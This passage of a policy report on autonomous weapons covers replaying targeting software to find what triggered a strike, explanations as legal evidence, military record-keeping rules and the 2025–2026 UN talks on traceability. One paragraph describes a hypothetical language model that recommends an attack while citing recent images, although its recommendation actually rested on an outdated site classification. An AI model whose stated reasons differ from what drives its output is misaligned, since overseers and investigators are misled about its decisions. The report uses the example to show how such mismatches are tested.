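Investigators who have the munition's exact software and its logged images can rerun the software, which is better than only explaining its output. They first replay the images unchanged. Suppose the software needed a launcher score of 0.80 to attack, and the log records 0.91. If the replay gives 0.62, the army has probably supplied the wrong version, or someone has altered the images. If the scores match, the investigators can change one thing at a time.

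| Image given to the software | Launcher score | Attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Logged image, unchanged | 0.91 | Yes |
| Pipes replaced with an empty truck bed | 0.34 | No |
| Cab replaced with another model's cab | 0.90 | Yes |
| Truck and pipes moved to a town street | 0.76 | No |
| Pipes stacked in the field, no truck | 0.58 | No |

The cab made almost no difference. The software needed the pipes, the truck and the farmland together to identify a launcher, so investigators should look for both the person who left long loads out of the training images and the person who collected the launcher images in fields. A heat map that highlighted only the pipes would have led them only to the first person. This test doesn't require anyone to divide credit among the features, and the army's own expert can repeat the test in every row.

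Edited images have to look real, or the software may react to the editing, as the farmland network did to its black rectangle. It is safer to photograph actual trucks, with and without pipes, through the same kind of camera. The viewing angle also matters. When Shaya trained radar networks on images taken at some downward angles and tested them at others, average accuracy was 57% when the angles differed by 15 degrees and 26% when they differed by 45 degrees. A test from the wrong height could therefore produce an error that the munition never made, or fail to reproduce one that it did.

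Shaya also found that gaps in the training data can bias errors toward particular vehicle types. When the test angle differed from the training angle by 45 degrees, networks identified vehicles correctly 22.4% of the time if no vehicle type had training images at the test angle. If most types had such images, accuracy on the missing types fell to 9.0%, and the networks mostly misidentified them as types that had the images. An army that added steep-angle images of launchers but none of farm trucks could make its munition more likely to attack a farm truck from above. A replay comparing the software before and after such an update would reveal this change, which could be attributed to whoever made the update.

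Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for a model with ten features and a score that cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 direct test runs are enough to detect at least 90% of the cases in which a small change to a feature matters, with no false alarms. At 20 milliseconds a run, that takes about seven minutes. Testing every combination of features would take far longer, so investigators still need some idea of where to look, which a heat map may provide.

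If the software uses earlier inputs, investigators need the whole sequence, with the settings and any stored tracks, rather than a single image. In Tempe, Uber's software repeatedly discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions, and a replay of one moment would not have shown this.

Investigators can also replay a language model, but one rerun proves little because these models usually pick among likely words partly at random. Suppose engineers run the model on a site's file 100 times, and it recommends an attack in 96 runs, usually citing recent images. They delete the images, and it still recommends an attack in 95 runs. They then change the site's classification from "naval facility" to "school", and the number falls to 2. The recommendation depended almost entirely on the old classification and hardly at all on the images the model cited. These tests are possible only if someone has kept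 the exact model, since a company that runs it on its own servers may replace it within months.

### What people had been told

Even if a replay convinced everyone that the munition attacked because it detected pipes on a truck in a field, a court would still not know who decided the munition was fit for use over farmland, or whether that person had heard about the pipes.

*A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest*, by Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger, discusses lawsuits for damages, but its account of what judges need also applies to autonomous weapons. Judges need an explanation of what caused the harm. They may also ask what explanations the users received before and during operation, because this bears on whether the users met their duty to monitor the system. The paper adds that a court may not always need to know in detail what happened inside the system,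 and that it may matter more whether the producer tested it for its operating environment and marketed it responsibly. It also argues that a producer should not escape liability by pleading that "It's Artificial Intelligence, so we don't know".

An explanation from before the strike can therefore be more useful as evidence than a better one made afterwards. Suppose that in March an engineer at the manufacturer emailed the official buying the munition a heat map that highlighted the field instead of the launcher. Even if the method that produced the map fails every test, the email would be evidence that both of them had a reason to check, and a prosecutor could ask what they did next. Similarly, a language model's paragraph about patrol boats helps show what information the approving officer had, whatever led the model to recommend the site.

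*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects that a list of influential features leaves "no explicit locus of responsibility", and proposes designing systems from the start so that people can inspect their reasoning. Investigators could then see which rule had led the munition to the truck. They would still need to read the approvals and messages, and talk to the people who wrote them, to find out who approved the rule and whether anyone had told them that farmers carry pipes.

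## Rules on record-keeping, traceability and investigation

Investigators can read an army's approvals and messages only if the army has kept them and is willing to hand them over. International law requires states to investigate suspected war crimes but has very few rules about the records an investigation would need.

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 require every state to "search for persons alleged to have committed" the gravest violations and to bring them before a court. Additional Protocol I requires commanders to report violations to the authorities. The ICRC's study of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states regardless of treaty, concludes that states must investigate alleged war crimes by their own forces.

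These duties depend on someone suspecting a crime, and the state that fired usually decides whether there are grounds for suspicion. After the truck strike, the army's lawyers could conclude within a day that the munition had malfunctioned, and no criminal investigation would follow. If the console overwrote its data every 30 days, the launch settings would be gone before anyone reopened the question. A state that does investigate can also choose an administrative inquiry instead of a criminal one.

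In 2019 the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, a law institute, published guidelines meant to narrow this discretion. Under these guidelines, armed forces should record their operations, secure evidence at the scene and report incidents up the chain of command. Criminal investigations should be independent, impartial, thorough and prompt. However, the guidelines mix existing law with good practice, so a state that keeps poor records has not necessarily broken a rule.

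States have accepted some duties to record how they use older weapons. One protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) requires armies to record where they lay mines. Another requires them, as far as practicable, to record and keep information on the explosive weapons they use, so that others can clear the unexploded ones. A mine is an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, so a record-keeping duty for such weapons would not be new. However, these records are meant to help people clear the ground, so they might show that the brigade had sent a munition over that road but not why the munition attacked the truck.

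### American policy

In 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI, one of which requires its systems to be "traceable". The relevant staff must have an appropriate understanding of a system, "including with transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". In the truck case, this would cover the choice of training images and the later tests. It would hardly cover the flight, because the principle concerns what people know about the system and how they built it, not what happened in a particular attack.

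The US Defense Department's main rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, whose current version dates from 2023. According to Military Times, it requires every such weapon to let its commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Senior officials must also review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them. An inquiry could use the files from those reviews to identify who accepted a weakness in the software. But the requirement on judgement covers what a weapon must allow, so a munition could meet it without recording whether the operator exercised any judgement.

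The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert panel that Congress created, called for audit trails in the government's AI systems in 2021, but it could only advise. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" fighting force and for redesigning military workflows around what AI can now do. The redesign would be a good time to add a log at each step, since the software already handles the inputs and clicks, but the Pentagon's main aim is to make decisions faster. None of these four texts requires a unit to log each engagement.

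Witnesses raised the same problem at a 2026 hearing of the US House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, wanted policymakers to ask whether anyone could audit a system's decisions afterwards. He warned that it may be difficult to reconstruct how a complex system produced a recommendation.

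### Records of civilian harm

Most investigations begin with a report of civilian deaths, so they depend on how an army collects such reports. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted an action plan to reduce and respond to civilian harm. The plan included a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence for analysis and training, which federal law requires the Pentagon to operate.

In May 2026 the department's inspector general published an audit of this work. It found that staff had left or moved to other jobs, funding had ended for a platform that managed data on civilian harm, and a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. The platform may be the greatest loss for investigators. If munitions hit trucks with long loads in three provinces over six months, each brigade might treat its own case as a freak accident, and only someone who could compare the reports would see that the software had a fault.

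The Pentagon also has to report to Congress every year on civilian casualties, under section 1057 of a defence law. The law does not specifically require it to state whether AI contributed to an incident, and Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed at the hearing that it should. A yes or no answer would invite argument, because at Minab the software may have ranked the site correctly from an outdated entry. Listing the systems that staff used and the date of the data in each would be more useful. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, wanted the Pentagon to review operations routinely and find out whether AI-assisted systems had identified the intended targets. Such reviews would also cover strikes that nobody had complained about.

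*Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) criticises Britain's Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm while it plans to automate more of its targeting. For years the ministry acknowledged only one civilian death from its air campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, in which the RAF used thousands of bombs and missiles. If that count is too low, the ministry cannot tell whether a new targeting system makes more mistakes than the people it assists.

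### Logging rules that exclude armies

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)", and the organisations that use them must keep the logs for at least six months. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Suppose a company sells the same person-detection software to a border police force and to an army. The Act would require only the police version to keep a log, although the army might kill someone because of what the software detected. The exclusion of military systems reflects EU governments' wish to keep control of their own defence, but it is hard to justify on technical grounds, since the company would already have written the logging code for the police.

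### A ban on weapons that nobody can explain

In *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, the campaign group Article 36 points out that civilian law has begun to require that automated systems be explainable and that people harmed by automated data processing receive explanations. The group proposes a similar legal requirement for autonomous weapons. It would prohibit weapons that function in certain ways, give officials a standard for reviewing weapons under development, and help courts judge how people had used the permitted ones.

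The effect of prohibiting weapons whose decisions cannot be explained would depend on what counts as an explanation. If a heat map were enough, the rule would prohibit almost nothing, because engineers can produce one for nearly any image model. If the rule required a calculation that a person can follow from the pixels to the decision, it would prohibit most weapons that use neural networks to recognise targets. An intermediate rule could require the army to keep the exact software and the images the weapon recorded. Outside investigators could then replay the attack to test what had triggered the strike, although the network itself would remain unreadable.

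An explicability requirement would also have to be combined with other rules, because even landmines, which are easy to explain, could satisfy it. Article 36 presents its proposal as only one part of a legal response.

Governments object on grounds of secrecy. At the UN talks in Geneva on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript, Turkey insisted that nothing in the final report should be read as requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. Secrecy is a serious reason not to show records to foreigners but a much weaker reason not to keep them, because an army can store its software under its own guard and still make it available to its own prosecutors.

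A second objection is military need. Armies want weapons that keep working when jamming cuts the radio link, and Russia argues that autonomous weapons could considerably reduce the harm war causes. But an army can support that claim only with reliable records of what its weapons hit, which strengthens the case for logs. The ban could also be limited to places where civilians are likely to be present.

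The feasibility objection is strongest against the strictest version of the proposal. Turkey said at the same talks that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for learning systems, and Chapa's warning about reconstructing recommendations supports a similar doubt about full explanations. But neither point makes it difficult to record which software version was running.

### Traceability in the UN talks

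Under the CCW, a group of government experts spent three years in Geneva drafting elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. The group worked by consensus, so any of the convention's 128 member states could block wording it opposed. Traceability was removed from the drafts, restored and then removed again.

| Draft | Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability |
|---|---|
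| 2025, earlier version | All four |
| 18 December 2025 | None |
| 7 July 2026 | All four |
| 3 September 2026 | Explainability gone, the other three kept |
| Final text, 4–5 September 2026 | None |

In its comments on the 2025 draft, Article 36 listed the four terms among the core elements of effective rules. The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) omits them and asks states to ensure, through testing, guidance and training, that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some participants in an online consultation in January noted that wording they had already agreed was missing. The July draft restored all four terms, and the ICRC (2026) argued that they would help put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

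Delegates did not agree on what traceability meant. The British delegate said in early September that the term was "generally not about tracing a weapon system back to an accountable decision maker", according to the automatic transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). She took it to mean reconstructing a system's life cycle, its data and the logic behind its outputs, and would have preferred to refer only to explainability. Under that definition, the munition in the truck case could be fully traceable if its records led back to the training images, even if they did not identify the officer who drew the search box.

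A delegate from Nottingham University proposed on 3 September, according to the United Nations transcript, that traceability should mean "recording, retaining, and reconstructing inputs, outputs, and behaviors". This came close to a duty to log each attack, since nobody can reconstruct what a munition's camera saw without a recording. But the definition left out the people involved, so an army could have complied without recording who approved the launch.

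That afternoon the United States said it preferred to delete the paragraph that contained the term, though it was willing to do more work on the concepts. Israel supported deletion and objected to "traceable" in particular, because it was unclear what standard the word set or how it related to the law of war. Pakistan replied that "we fail to see how accountability can be ensured without the notion of traceability". Ireland, Panama, Austria, Switzerland, Belgium and Peru also wanted to keep the paragraph, and several offered to adjust its wording.

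Israel had a point about the vague wording, but Nottingham's definition showed that delegates could have made it precise. Pakistan overstated its case, since a court can sometimes establish responsibility from orders and testimony alone. However, Pakistan's claim is nearly right for a munition that destroys itself unobserved. The paragraph was also less demanding than the dispute suggests. As Switzerland noted, it set out what states "should" do, which made it a recommendation.

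The group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September, after the chair had proposed stopping the clock so that it would formally still be the 4th. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final version removed all four terms, along with references to design and development. It attributes the weakening to certain states, including Russia and the United States. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

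The adopted text retains a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances, according to the summary by the chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. An army can meet that requirement by training its operators before an attack, whereas traceability would also have required evidence to be kept for use afterwards. The text is non-binding, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

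The clause on investigations also weakened during the talks. The December draft provided that states "must ensure effective internal mechanisms for the investigation, reporting and appropriate action" after incidents that might involve violations. By 3 September the clause no longer mentioned investigation or reporting, and the British delegate said the sentence seemed to lack an object. The United States wanted to replace "must" with "need to" because it did not think the clause reflected a current legal obligation. Russia wanted "are encouraged to".

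Ukraine argued that effective mechanisms of investigation are part of customary law and that the duty does not fall exclusively within a state's internal jurisdiction. Peru was willing to drop the word "internal", which would have left room for an outside investigator. A government can accept that it must investigate a particular suspected crime and still deny that it must maintain a permanent system for finding such crimes. It is then free to dismantle such a system, as the Pentagon partly did with its work on civilian harm.

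In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The CCW's review conference, which ended on 21 November, instead gave government experts two years to work out an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity.

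The experts could put traceability back into the text, but the states that opposed it in September can oppose it again. The 163 supporters could instead negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. That treaty would probably have stronger rules on records, but the United States and Russia might not join it.

### Who could inspect the records

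A binding duty to keep logs would not settle who may read them. The CCW has no inspectors, and the state that fired usually conducts the investigation. Sometimes the same command investigates itself, as after the Vincennes shootdown and the Minab strike. Allies can get more access, as when the British board obtained American data after a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, but civilians killed in a strike rarely have a government allied with the attacker to request data on their behalf. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch told the congressional hearing that information about military AI has often come from journalists and whistleblowers rather than governments.

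Courts can sometimes review a state's own investigation. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights reviewed Germany's investigation of a 2009 airstrike near Kunduz, Afghanistan. A German colonel had ordered American aircraft to bomb two stolen fuel tankers, killing dozens of people, many of them civilians. German prosecutors closed the case because the colonel had believed that only insurgents were there. A father who lost two sons complained that the investigation was inadequate, but the court found no violation. It gave weight to radio recordings and infrared images from the aircraft, which the colonel could not have altered. If nobody had been in contact with the weapon during the strike, there would have been no such recordings to check his account against.

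Additional Protocol I also created a standing group of fifteen experts, the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, to investigate alleged grave violations. It can act only if the states concerned accept its role. The United States has never joined the Protocol, and Russia withdrew its general acceptance of the commission in 2019. The commission conducted its first inquiry in 2017 at the request of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, after a mine killed a paramedic on one of that organization's patrols in eastern Ukraine. The investigators concluded that the patrol had not been the intended target.

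The International Criminal Court, which can prosecute individuals, can examine the strike in Zaporizhzhia because Ukraine is a member. Neither Iran nor the United States has joined, so to examine the Minab strike the court would need Iran's consent or a referral from the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto. States can also withhold documents from the court on national security grounds.

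Judges may draw conclusions from an army's refusal to open its files, even when nobody can force it to do so. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters. Britain could not easily prove that Albania had known about the mines, because Albania controlled the coast. The International Court of Justice therefore allowed Britain to rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence. A court could apply the same reasoning to weapon logs. If only the army held the log of the munition that hit the truck and it refused to produce it, judges could more readily accept the families' account of the strike.

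The same judgment shows that judges can be reluctant to go further. Britain refused to produce some of its naval orders, citing secrecy, and the court did not hold the refusal against it. Drawing an inference from missing records would also suit a claim against a state better than the criminal trial of a munition's operator, because the operator does not decide whether the army releases the log.
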